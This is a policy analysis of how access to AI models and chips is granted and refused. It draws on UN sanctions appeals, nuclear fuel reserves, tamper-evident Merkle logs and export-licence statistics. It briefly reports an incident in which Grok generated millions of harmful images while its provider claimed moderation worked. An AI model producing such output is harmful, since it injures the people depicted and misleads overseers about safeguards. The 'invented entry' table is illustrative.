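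These procedures are poorly suited to models served online. Governments designed them for shipments they could not call back, so it made sense to settle disagreements first. A developer can end a customer's access to an online model within minutes, so a government that is unsure could allow access, watch how the customer uses the model and end access later. There are also far too many decisions for a committee to consult on each one. CoCom handled at most about 1,800 requests a year in the mid-1970s, while in early 2026 Anthropic was banning more accounts than that every hour.

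A no-undercut rule between developers would also have hurt the security researcher whom OpenAI's system rejected and Anthropic approved at once, because Anthropic would first have had to consult OpenAI. The "essentially identical" standard would be hard to apply, since two companies' models differ and the same person can open an account under another name. Shared notices might still work for the few organisations seeking the least restricted cyber models, where developers already check each applicant, if applicants could see and correct them.

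Model weights are closer to chips than to a chat service, because a government that objects has to do so before the transfer.

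## What do UN sanctions lists and nuclear fuel supply teach about appeals and guarantees?

Supplier groups do not let a refused buyer take part in their consultations. The UN Security Council used to run its terrorism sanctions in much the same way, but since 2010 an independent official has heard people who want to get off the list. Nuclear fuel supply offers a different kind of protection, a reserve stock for countries whose suppliers have cut them off.

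### Listed on secret evidence

The UN Security Council first sanctioned an individual, Osama bin Laden, in 2000. Its list now covers people and groups tied to Al-Qaida and ISIL. Every UN member must freeze a listed person's money and bar them from entering or crossing its territory. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) quotes a senior UN official who recalled that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset".

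A committee of all 15 Council members runs the list. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), any country can propose a name, and the committee adds it if no member objects or asks for more time within ten working days. The person need not have been charged with a crime, because the sanctions are meant to prevent attacks rather than punish them. The proposing government must explain its case in detail, but it can keep its identity and parts of the explanation confidential. The committee publishes a summary of its reasons on the day it adds the name. The listed person has had no chance to reply by then, much like a company that BIS puts on the Entity List.

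### The Kadi rulings

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. Kadi had nowhere to appeal at the UN. From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the name. From 2006 they could also write to a UN office called the Focal Point, which passed requests to the committee without judging them.

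Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2008 the EU's top court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had not told him why he was listed, so he could not defend himself. The court left the freeze in force for three months to let the EU correct the mistake. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*, the UN committee then let the EU send him the committee's summary of reasons. The EU then listed him again.

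Kadi now had the reasons for the freeze, and he disputed whether they were true. One properly supported reason would have been enough to keep the freeze, but in 2013 the court went through them one by one, with his replies, and found that none came with evidence of his involvement in terrorism. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the European Commission had no evidence to disclose because the UN had given it only the summary.

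The court had no power over the UN list, but the 2008 ruling meant that European governments might have to stop enforcing sanctions that the UN Charter obliges them to enforce. Other countries might then take the obligation less seriously. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, a step that *Non-Judicial Adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) says it took "grudgingly". Kadi petitioned the office, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012, nine months before he won his second case.

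*European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017) argues that the rulings opened a major gap in the multilateral sanctions system, since governments often rely on intelligence that they will not show to a foreign court. The pattern of later lawsuits suggests that an appeal inside the UN has narrowed this gap. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 18 legal challenges to UN listings before the office began work, 17 of them against this list. They found no new challenge to it after 2016, while people on other UN lists kept suing. A slower pace of new terrorism listings could explain part of the decline.

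### The Ombudsperson's procedure

A listed person or organisation can petition the Ombudsperson directly, without a lawyer or government support. The timetable below uses the case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, as described in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025).

| Stage | Time allowed | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| The Ombudsperson asks governments for information | Four months, with up to two more | 28 December 2023 to 28 June 2024 |
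| The Ombudsperson interviews the petitioner and writes a report with a recommendation | Two months, with up to two more | Until 28 October 2024 |
| The committee reads the report and questions the Ombudsperson | 30 days, once translators have put the report into all six UN languages | Meeting on 23 December 2024 |
| The committee considers a recommendation to delist | Ten working days if nobody objects, otherwise 60 days | Removed on 21 February 2025 |

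If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, the name stays and the case ends. In three recent cases of this kind, the committee confirmed the listing on the day it heard the report.

If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after ten working days unless a member objects. Under a rule adopted in 2011, a name that draws an objection still comes off 60 days after the chair circulates the request, unless all 15 members object in writing or one member asks for the case to go to the Security Council. If the case goes to the Council, the sanctions stay in force until it decides.

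Before 2011, one committee member could block a removal, just as one member could block a sale in CoCom. Under the new rule, 14 objections are not enough to keep a name on the list.

Referral to the Council is the weak point, because any of the five permanent members could then veto a removal from the list. Biersteker and van den Herik point out that the Ombudsperson cannot make binding decisions. But a member that used the referral would have to defend its objection before the full Council, which may deter members from using it. As of January 2025, the Council had never overturned one of the Ombudsperson's recommendations.

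The 60-day rule also seems to have mattered in practice. Dumont came off the list exactly 60 days after the committee heard his case. Yassine Chekkouri, the last person to succeed before him, waited 63 days. If nobody had objected, both should have been removed several weeks earlier, so at least one government probably objected in each case and lost. The office does not publish objections, however, so a delay in circulating the requests could also explain the timing.

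### Results and weaknesses

By 28 March 2025 the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions. Of the 105 that had gone through the whole procedure, 72 (69 percent) succeeded, which removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the sanctions list. Anthropic reversed about 11 percent of the bans that users appealed in early 2026. The two rates are weak evidence of which gatekeeper makes more mistakes, because people who petition the UN have often been listed for many years and may have changed in that time.

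An appeals process that relies on people to apply will miss those who don't know it exists. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson receives few petitions. Its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) records none in the six months to late September 2024, although the sanctions list had about 340 entries that year. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, suspected that many listed people did not know they could apply, and spent part of 2024 explaining the procedure in South-East Asia.

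Getting evidence is also difficult, because the Ombudsperson can ask governments for information but cannot compel them to answer. In the two cases that finished during those same six months, seven governments did not reply. The office has 22 standing arrangements and one single-case arrangement for seeing classified material, and it must keep secret whatever the supplying government wants kept secret. Petitioners used to get only a summary of the Ombudsperson's report. In June 2024, the Council decided that they should get the full report, with only security-sensitive passages removed.

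The Ombudsperson asks whether there is good enough reason to list the person today, not whether the committee was right to list them originally. Someone who has left a militant group can therefore succeed without disproving the old accusations. But someone who was never involved cannot get a finding that the committee made a mistake. A petitioner who loses cannot appeal, and can apply again only with relevant new information.

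The office is also less independent than it appears. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on budget approval, and in his 2024 report he complained that the office still wasn't fully autonomous from the UN Secretariat. In one case, a UN cash shortage forced him to cancel an interview and ask for two more months. He resigned in March 2025 with effect from 1 October, giving early notice so that the UN could avoid another vacancy. During an earlier one, a petition had stalled because nobody could decide it. The office's current mandate, set by a 2024 vote in which Russia abstained, runs until June 2027.

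People on most other UN lists have a weaker appeal. In 2024 these lists, covering countries such as Libya, North Korea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, held 520 of the UN's 864 listings. The Council strengthened their Focal Point that July, and it can now gather information for four months, spend two months in dialogue with the petitioner and write a report. But the report is not allowed to include a recommendation, so a 60-day rule would have nothing to put into effect. Biersteker and van den Herik advise the Focal Point to arrange its reports so that readers can see an "implicit recommendation".

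Governments can also remove names without a petition. In February 2026 the committee delisted the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, three months after its former leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had become Syria's president, was delisted. Security Council Report (2026) links the two decisions. That route does not help people whom banks mistake for someone on the list. They can instead send proof of identity through the Focal Point, and the committee is supposed to answer within 60 days if it considers a reply appropriate.

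### Could BIS copy the 60-day rule?

A single department can block a company's removal from BIS's Entity List. BIS could adopt the UN's rule instead. An examiner with a security clearance would read the file, hear from the company and recommend whether to remove it. If the examiner recommended removal, the company would come off the list after 60 days unless every department objected or one of them took the case to a higher body.

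This might work better in the US government than at the UN. A president could order departments to open their files to the examiner, whereas the UN Ombudsperson has to persuade sovereign governments. A more serious objection is that a department's intelligence may rest on a source it will not reveal even to a cleared colleague. The right to refer a case upwards would cover such cases, and an annual count of referrals would show whether departments were abusing it.

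BIS has less reason than the Security Council to make such a change. The Council depended on European governments to freeze assets, and the Kadi rulings could have stopped them from doing so. BIS relies mainly on American companies and on its power over goods made with American technology. A Malaysian court cannot order Nvidia to ship chips, and Congress has barred most review by American courts.

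### The Tarapur cut-off

Even a successful appeal takes time. Dumont's took nearly 14 months, which would be too long for a power station that has run out of fuel.

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two reactors at Tarapur, on India's west coast, and India agreed to use only American fuel there. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a different reactor. International inspectors were monitoring Tarapur, and nobody had shown that India had diverted fuel from it.

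Congress then changed the conditions through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not count as nuclear-weapon states now had to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities before they could receive American fuel. India refused, arguing that the 1963 agreement contained no such condition. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously declined to approve two shipments. President Carter overrode the commission, and the House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments. The Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46, and the exports could go ahead because blocking them required both chambers.

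India could not base its energy policy on a fuel supply that depended on a margin of two votes. In 1982 India and the United States agreed that France would take over the supply. China and Russia later supplied fuel too, although Russia paused for a time because of its commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

India had a signed agreement and a plant under inspection, but a later American law still overrode the promise of fuel because of something India had done elsewhere. The Malaysian university is in a similar position, because BIS's November rule covers the whole country to address the risk that other buyers will divert chips. Tarapur kept running because other governments were willing to sell it fuel. When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it obtained American support for building its own strategic fuel reserve.

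### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, pledged $50 million to start the reserve, using money from the investor Warren Buffett. Governments brought the total to about $150 million, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. The reserve holds 90 tonnes, enough for the first full load of fuel in a typical large reactor.

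The IAEA's governing board fixed the conditions for a sale in December 2010:

- An exceptional event has interrupted the country's fuel supply, and it cannot buy a replacement on the market or from another government.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
- The country has an agreement in force that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection.

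The head of the IAEA decides whether a country meets the conditions, and the board does not vote on each sale. The country pays the market price in advance so that the IAEA can buy replacement uranium. The country must not enrich the fuel further, or reprocess or resell it without permission, but it does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

The governments settled the conditions for releasing fuel before they knew who would apply, so none of them could shape the rules to punish a particular customer. An official only has to check whether an applicant meets them. Politics can still have some influence through the second condition, because a country loses its eligibility while the board is examining a problem there, even if the board later finds nothing wrong.

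India would not qualify for the fuel bank, because its agreement with the IAEA covers only the facilities it has chosen to open to inspection. The bank was designed to protect against fuel cut-offs, yet the best-known victim of one could not use it. The suppliers would say the condition is meant to exclude countries like India. A bank like this gives a country outside the rules no more protection than the suppliers already did.

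No country is known to have bought fuel from the bank, so nobody knows how well it would work in a supply crisis. The bank could still be worthwhile, as insurance can be even without a claim. A buyer would also need a manufacturer to turn the uranium into fuel rods designed for its reactor, and the manufacturer's government could block their export.

### Would a reserve of chips work?

Uranium fuel stored in 2019 will still work in 2039 if someone maintains the cylinders, but AI chips lose most of their relative value within a few years. Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, has 7.2 times the processing performance of its A100, introduced in 2020, by BIS's measure (36,000 ÷ 4,992). A reserve that had bought 1,000 A100s in 2020 would therefore have the processing performance of about 139 B200s.

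Keeping a stock of chips up to date would be expensive. Suppose a reserve held 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and replaced a quarter of them every year. The replacement chips alone would cost $75 million a year, so two years of them would cost as much as the fuel bank raised in total. In a shortage, other buyers would resent 10,000 chips sitting idle.

A better design would reserve working capacity. Cloud companies in several countries could promise a small share of their machines and hand them over within a week when an eligible applicant needed them. Until then, the companies could rent these machines to customers who accept interruptions. This would keep the reserve as modern as the companies' own equipment. Applicants would pay the market rate, as applicants for uranium would.

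The reserve would also need to limit how much computing power each applicant could use. A reactor takes a known amount of fuel, but there is no natural limit to how much computing power a developer can use. A reserve of 10,000 H100s could supply 156 universities with 64 chips each. But a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole reserve for more than nine months, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

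American law is a bigger obstacle than cost. The IAEA owns the uranium in its reserve, and Kazakhstan has agreed to let it leave. But most advanced chips stay under US export controls wherever they are, and BIS can revoke a licence without notice. For a chip reserve to be reliable, BIS would have to authorise its use in advance and give up the power to cancel that permission for applicants who met the conditions. Russia made a similar promise for a separate reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, agreeing to issue export permits whenever the IAEA requested a delivery. Since the invasion of Ukraine, some buyers might doubt that promise, and buyers of American chips could have the same doubt after 2026.

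BIS might agree to this for some kinds of refusal, but it will not let a reserve supply a buyer it suspects will pass chips to a foreign army. The fuel bank can supply a buyer despite a supplier's suspicion because IAEA inspectors check the buyer independently, but no comparable body inspects how organisations use AI chips. A reserve is more realistic when the interruption has nothing to do with the applicant, as with Nvidia's reported halt to shipments across Southeast Asia in November. Even then, the Malaysian university would have to prove why it had no chips. Its distributor said only that it could not deliver, which would not satisfy a condition like the IAEA's first one.

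### Would a reserve of models work?

A reserve could run out of chips to run models, but not of models themselves, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Depositing a frontier model's weights with an international body, which seems the obvious equivalent of the fuel bank, would create another copy for thieves to target. Anyone who stole it could remove the safeguards and keep the model forever. The deposit would also need a new version every few months.

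For most customers, an older model would be a good enough reserve. The June order against Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company could keep offering its earlier models. Developers could promise in their contracts to keep the previous model available for a fixed period whenever they withdraw a newer one. The hospital in Lyon would then have had a less capable tool for 19 days instead of none. The promise would fail if a government order covered the older models too, unless the government had agreed beforehand to exempt certain existing users, such as hospitals. The exemption would not apply to a user the government had evidence against.

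An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would keep working even then, because no supplier can switch it off. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest commercial ones, but they are Chinese, which some hospitals' rules may not allow, and China's draft export controls could affect future models. The hospital would have to buy the machines and test the model on its own work beforehand, because doctors could not safely switch to an unfamiliar system on the day the usual one stopped working.

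## How can access decisions be recorded so that outsiders can check them?

The distributor's reply would not prove to a chip reserve why the Malaysian university had no chips. A written record of BIS's refusal would be much better evidence, if the university could get a copy and be sure nobody had rewritten it.

### What a decision record contains

Suppose BIS refuses the distributor's application because one of the university's partners shares an address with a sanctioned firm. A useful record of that refusal would have eight fields.

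| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Application of 7 December 2026: 64 Nvidia H200 chips for crop-disease research at a public university in Malaysia |
| Rule version | Licence requirement for Malaysia, in the text published on 19 November 2026 |
| Evidence relied on | Company register extract from May 2023 that lists the sanctioned firm at the partner's address; one intelligence report |
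| Decision-maker | A named BIS licensing officer, after Defense and State recommended refusal |
| Outcome | Refused; notice sent on 2 March 2027, final on 16 April |
| Reasons | The partner could pass the chips to the firm at the same address |
| Expiry | Stops counting against the university on 2 March 2028 unless BIS renews it |
| Appeal result | Reversed on 14 June 2027, because the firm had left the building in 2024 |

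The university wins this appeal because the date in the evidence field shows that BIS relied on an old register. The rule version matters because regulations change and BIS can leave a rule's text in place after abandoning the rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule.

Gatekeepers often leave it unclear who decides on access and when it expires. Lavinda found that six academic programmes stated no duration and that five to seven, depending on how strictly one reads the terms, did not specify who was liable for how researchers used the access. The university in that study told staff which office to contact but not who would decide or how long the decision would take.

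The result of an appeal is not known when a request for access is refused, so officials have to add it to the record later. Adding it as a second entry that refers to the first is safer than editing the first, because outsiders could not tell an honest edit from a cover-up.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 32 bytes. A tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If BIS gave the university the hash of its record in March and later changed "2023" to "2026" in the record, the university could prove that the record had changed.

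A log operator can protect a series of records by putting the hash of each record into the next one. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, uses such a chain. But checking an old record against the newest hash means working through every record in between. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The operator hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, called the root. The operator then signs and publishes it.

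Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven records. If the university's record is the fourth, it can check that the log includes it like this:

1. It hashes its own copy of the record.
2. It joins the result to the hash of the third record, which the log supplies, and hashes the pair.
3. It joins that to a hash covering the first and second records, and hashes again.
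4. It joins that to a hash covering the fifth, sixth and seventh records, and hashes once more.

If the result matches the published root, the record is in the log. The university needed three hashes from the log and did not see anyone else's record. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A log of 80 million records needs at least 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that used about 3 kilobytes for a log of that size.

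A similar proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log had four records on Monday and seven on Friday, and the university saved Monday's root. The operator supplies one hash covering the three new records. The university joins it to Monday's root and hashes the pair. If the result matches Friday's root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes take a few more hashes, but a proof for a log of a million records never needs more than 21.

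An operator can defeat both proofs by keeping two logs. BIS could show the university a log that includes its refusal and show Congress another that omits it, and both logs would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the remedy outside their standard. To detect a second log, people who use the log have to compare the roots they received. A US agency could make that easy by printing its root, which is 64 characters long, in the Federal Register every week.

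### Certificate Transparency

Websites have relied on such logs for more than a decade. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. A team led by Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that dates to 2013, according to McPherrin (2025) in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*.

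Certificate authorities use the logs because many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have accepted it. Anyone can read the logs. Website owners look for certificates they did not request, and security firms and researchers look for wider problems. The log operators do not check whether a certificate is legitimate.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case in which nobody was watching closely. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

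All twelve certificates were in public logs, but the first had been there for about 18 months before outsiders raised the alarm. Cloudflare runs its own logs and sends its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. Its alerts did not cover numerical addresses, and it had not switched them on for all its own domains because there were too many to review. Staff also misjudged two private reports. They responded on 3 September 2025 to a public message (Zhang 2025, *Incident Report*), and Fina had revoked every certificate less than 20 hours later.

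Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one", because most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require proof of logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the log. The case suggests that an access log would need good mathematics, someone paid to read it, and some loss for gatekeepers who bypass it.

Running the log should not cost much. The newer design for Certificate Transparency logs can run on a single server for an estimated $10,000 a year. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the cloud bill for the older logs at Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, at nearly a million dollars a year. Those logs held 7 to 10 terabytes per six-month section, and Let's Encrypt has since closed them. Certificate Transparency still has few independent operators. Valsorda, who created the newer design, calls the list "uncomfortably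 short", and certificate authorities run most of the logs themselves.

Recording access decisions would take far less space than recording certificates. At 2 kilobytes each, records of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would fill about 23 gigabytes, about 1/300 the size of one old Let's Encrypt section. The staff time needed to write useful reasons would cost more than the storage.

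### Receipts for people who are refused

Certificate Transparency works because a website has to show its certificate to every visitor. Customs could similarly require an approved chip buyer to show a receipt from the log before releasing the shipment, and BIS would then have to log every licence it granted. But a refused buyer has no shipment for customs to check, so a gatekeeper could hide a refusal by never logging it.

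One way to make access decisions checkable is to log each request before anyone considers it. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes this for cases where an AI system refuses a request. The system logs each attempt before any safety check, then logs exactly one outcome. The number of attempts should therefore equal the number of refusals, answers and errors combined. Kamimura was responding to a January 2026 incident in which Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider said that its moderation was working.

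The same method would work for access decisions. If a developer logged 1,000 applications, 600 approvals and 370 refusals, an outsider could see that 30 applicants were still waiting or had been forgotten. The unanswered request in Lavinda's study would show up in such a count.

Someone could still make the totals balance by deleting an application together with its outcome, but the proof that the log has only grown would expose the deletion. Kamimura's draft makes it optional to give the reason for a refusal and to identify the policy. That would be a mistake for access decisions, since a refused applicant needs both. The draft also reports that no outside organisation is known to have implemented the scheme.

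### Checking a record without publishing it

The university's record mentions an intelligence report and a private order, so BIS could not simply publish it. It could instead publish a "commitment" to the record, which *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares to a message in a lockbox. Nobody can read or change the message, but whoever has the key can later open the box in public.

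An ordinary hash doesn't hide a record well if people can guess its contents. With 200 countries, three possible outcomes and 365 dates, there are only 219,000 combinations, and a laptop could hash them all in about a second to find the match. BIS can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it. It later reveals both the content and the number so that outsiders can check them against the hash.

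If BIS makes a separate commitment for each field, it can open some fields and keep others closed. The university would receive the register extract and the reasons, and could confirm that they match the entry made in March. It would see that one piece of evidence had been withheld, but not what that evidence was. A reviewer with a security clearance could open every field and confirm that the university's extracts came from the same record.

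| Reader | When | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The day BIS decides | The commitment and the date on which BIS must open it |
| University and distributor | With the notice of refusal | Every field except the intelligence report |
| Cleared reviewer | On request | The whole record |
| Public | After a fixed delay, such as two years | The record without intelligence sources or commercial details |

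This plan adapts a proposal for US courts from *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018). Judges often seal surveillance orders so that suspects do not find out about them. Many seals are meant to be temporary, but courts forget them and the orders stay secret. Under the proposal, a judge would publish a commitment to each order along with the date its seal expires. People could then demand that the court unseal orders they might otherwise never have known about.

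Even a closed commitment can reveal that a decision was made. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, a criminal group might change its behaviour on learning that a local judge had approved any surveillance at all. Likewise, if only one company was known to have applied for a restricted model, its competitors would learn from a new entry the next day that the developer had decided. Gatekeepers could reduce this problem by publishing a week's entries together.

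The commitment is also useless if the gatekeeper loses or destroys the content or the random number, so a separate office, such as an inspector general's, should keep a copy of both.

Frankle and colleagues also describe how courts could publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. The same method could work for developers. Suppose three companies want to publish the total number of applicants they have refused. A company with 120 refusals splits that number into three pieces, such as 700, −650 and 70, then keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other companies. The others do the same, and each company publishes the sum of the pieces it holds. These three sums add up to the correct total, but no company learns another's figure from the pieces it receives. With only three companies, though, two could work together to find the third's figure by subtracting their own from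 the total.

Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies related methods to cases where the rule itself is secret. The White House could publish a cryptographic commitment to its undisclosed framework for reviewing frontier models. A reviewer with security clearance could then check whether officials applied the same text to two developers or changed it in between.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to have secure access to AI developers' non-public information. The paper focuses on safety and security, but auditors with that access could also examine a sample of the access requests that developers refused.

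### Proposals for AI and computing power

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, provided a general standard for such logs in June 2026. An organisation signs a statement, a log operator records it, and the organisation gets a receipt that anyone can check. The statement can be encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard with software supply chains in mind, but a licence refusal is also a signed statement, so an agency would not have to invent its own format.

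Most proposals for AI, though, would record what users do rather than how gatekeepers treat them. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) call for full identity checks and usage logs for everyone who uses the most capable systems. They also recommend that an independent body certify each system's tier, but they say much less about recording why an applicant was turned away. Under their plan, a hospital would have to account for how it used a model, but the developer would not be equally accountable for cutting off the hospital's access.

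*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes the closest match for access decisions, a system for research funding agencies that use AI to assess applications. The AI would run in a protected part of a processor, which would sign a statement of what it ran, and the agency would log that statement. An outsider could then check that the agency used the approved model, scoring guide and instructions, assessed the file the applicant submitted, and left the output unchanged. OpenAI could use a similar system for its automated checks on security researchers. A rejected researcher could then find out whether OpenAI had applied its current rules, though not whether those rules were sensible.

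*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests software that issues lasting receipts for automated policy decisions. Each receipt includes the policy applied and the evidence. The software has no outside witnesses, so a company running it alone could still keep two versions of its log.

Gaps are easier to find in records of computing power than in records of decisions, because a data centre has a fixed capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which receipts for all the work done must add up to what the chips could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the receipts cover 650,000, the operator has to explain the other 70,000. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, those hours would be enough for about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's notification threshold. Decisions have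 no similar total to check against, because nobody knows in advance how many requests a gatekeeper will receive.

The receipts are still hard to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model, but these would not reveal an undeclared data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such certificates need more research before governments can rely on them for AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) avoids trusting the chips by proposing to record fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks.

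### What a log cannot show

A log can prove that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with. Even a perfect log would have preserved Toshiba Machine's lie about its milling machines. Nor can a log prove that a gatekeeper's decisions were fair, because an unfair refusal can be recorded correctly. To find bias, someone has to sample the records and compare decisions in similar cases.

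Recorded reasons can also be misleading, because an official who expects outsiders to read the record may write "diversion risk" and leave out the real motive. A log is better at proving when someone gave a reason than whether it was the real one. For example, dated entries would have shown immediately that the Pentagon wrote its justification for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk only after announcing the decision.

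Requests that nobody writes down are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic says officials described the Fable 5 jailbreak to the company only verbally. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the agency and the company both log each contact, so that the company's log would show any request the agency left out. They concede that this fails when both sides agree to stay silent. A developer that needs export licences from the department making the request has a good reason to agree.

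Congress could make a government order legally binding only once officials log it, with a short grace period for emergencies. A company that received an order by telephone could then ask for it in writing without seeming uncooperative. This rule would have covered the June letter to Anthropic, but not OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, which the administration requested but did not order.

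## How can an auditor tell whether decisions were correct and even-handed?

Someone has to read and judge a log's entries. The public cannot do that for American chip exports, because BIS publishes only a few totals and the law keeps individual files confidential.

### What BIS publishes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS compares this average with 60 days in 2024 and the legal limit of 90 days. Its critics prefer to compare it with fiscal 2023. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* gives an average of 38 days for that year, with nearly 38,000 applications and an approval rate of 85 percent. BIS's report does not divide the 2025 total into approvals and refusals.

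An average for processed applications also leaves out those still waiting. If BIS decided 90 easy applications in 40 days each and left ten hard ones untouched for two years, the average would stay at 40 days until it decided the hard ones. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), some companies had applications pending for one to two years, and only 30 percent of respondents thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, though such surveys probably attract companies with grievances. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Washington think tank CSIS also found waits far above the official average, but it warned that its sample leaned towards chip-related exports. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained of reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

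Counts of refusals can mislead too. Over three years, the State Department's arms-export office did not approve 28 percent of applications involving South Korea, but it formally denied only three applications, an official told Export Compliance Daily (2025). It returned almost all the other unapproved applications because they were incomplete or it needed more information. An exporter whose application is repeatedly returned has no licence but isn't counted as refused, so an auditor should follow each request to its final outcome.

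### Who may read the files

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, BIS must withhold licence applications, decisions and investigation evidence from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. A freedom of information request does not override this rule.

Congress has much better access. The chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can ask for any of this information, but the committee may publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that withholding it would harm the national interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can also see the files but can pass confidential details only to Congress.

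A 2025 law requires BIS to send congressional committees a yearly report naming applicants, buyers, items, values and outcomes. Export Compliance Daily (2025) notes that the report covers only buyers that are both in a country under a US arms embargo and on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. The Malaysian university would not appear in it. Mondaq adds that Congress could already request everything in the report.

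### What Britain publishes

Britain publishes far more. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these outcomes for standard export licences, which cover military and dual-use goods.

| Outcome in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Issued | 10,414 |
| No licence needed | 2,865 |
| Withdrawn by the exporter, or stopped for lack of information | 1,226 |
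| Refused | 501 |
| Revoked after issue | 4 |

Even with these figures, the refusal rate depends on what one counts. The annual report gives 3.6 percent because it includes applications that turned out not to need a licence (and a few refusals of other licence types). The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) leaves those applications out and gives 5 percent. If every withdrawn or stopped application also counted as a failure, the rate would be 14 percent.

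Britain also publishes the reasons for refusals. In 2025 officials cited the risk of diversion 437 times, more than any other reason. A senior official who took no part in the original decision hears each appeal. These officials decided 91 appeals in 2025, taking a median of 36 days, and overturned four refusals. The low reversal rate could mean that the first decisions were careful or that senior officials tend to side with their colleagues, and an auditor would have to read the files to find out.

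### What 59 files can prove

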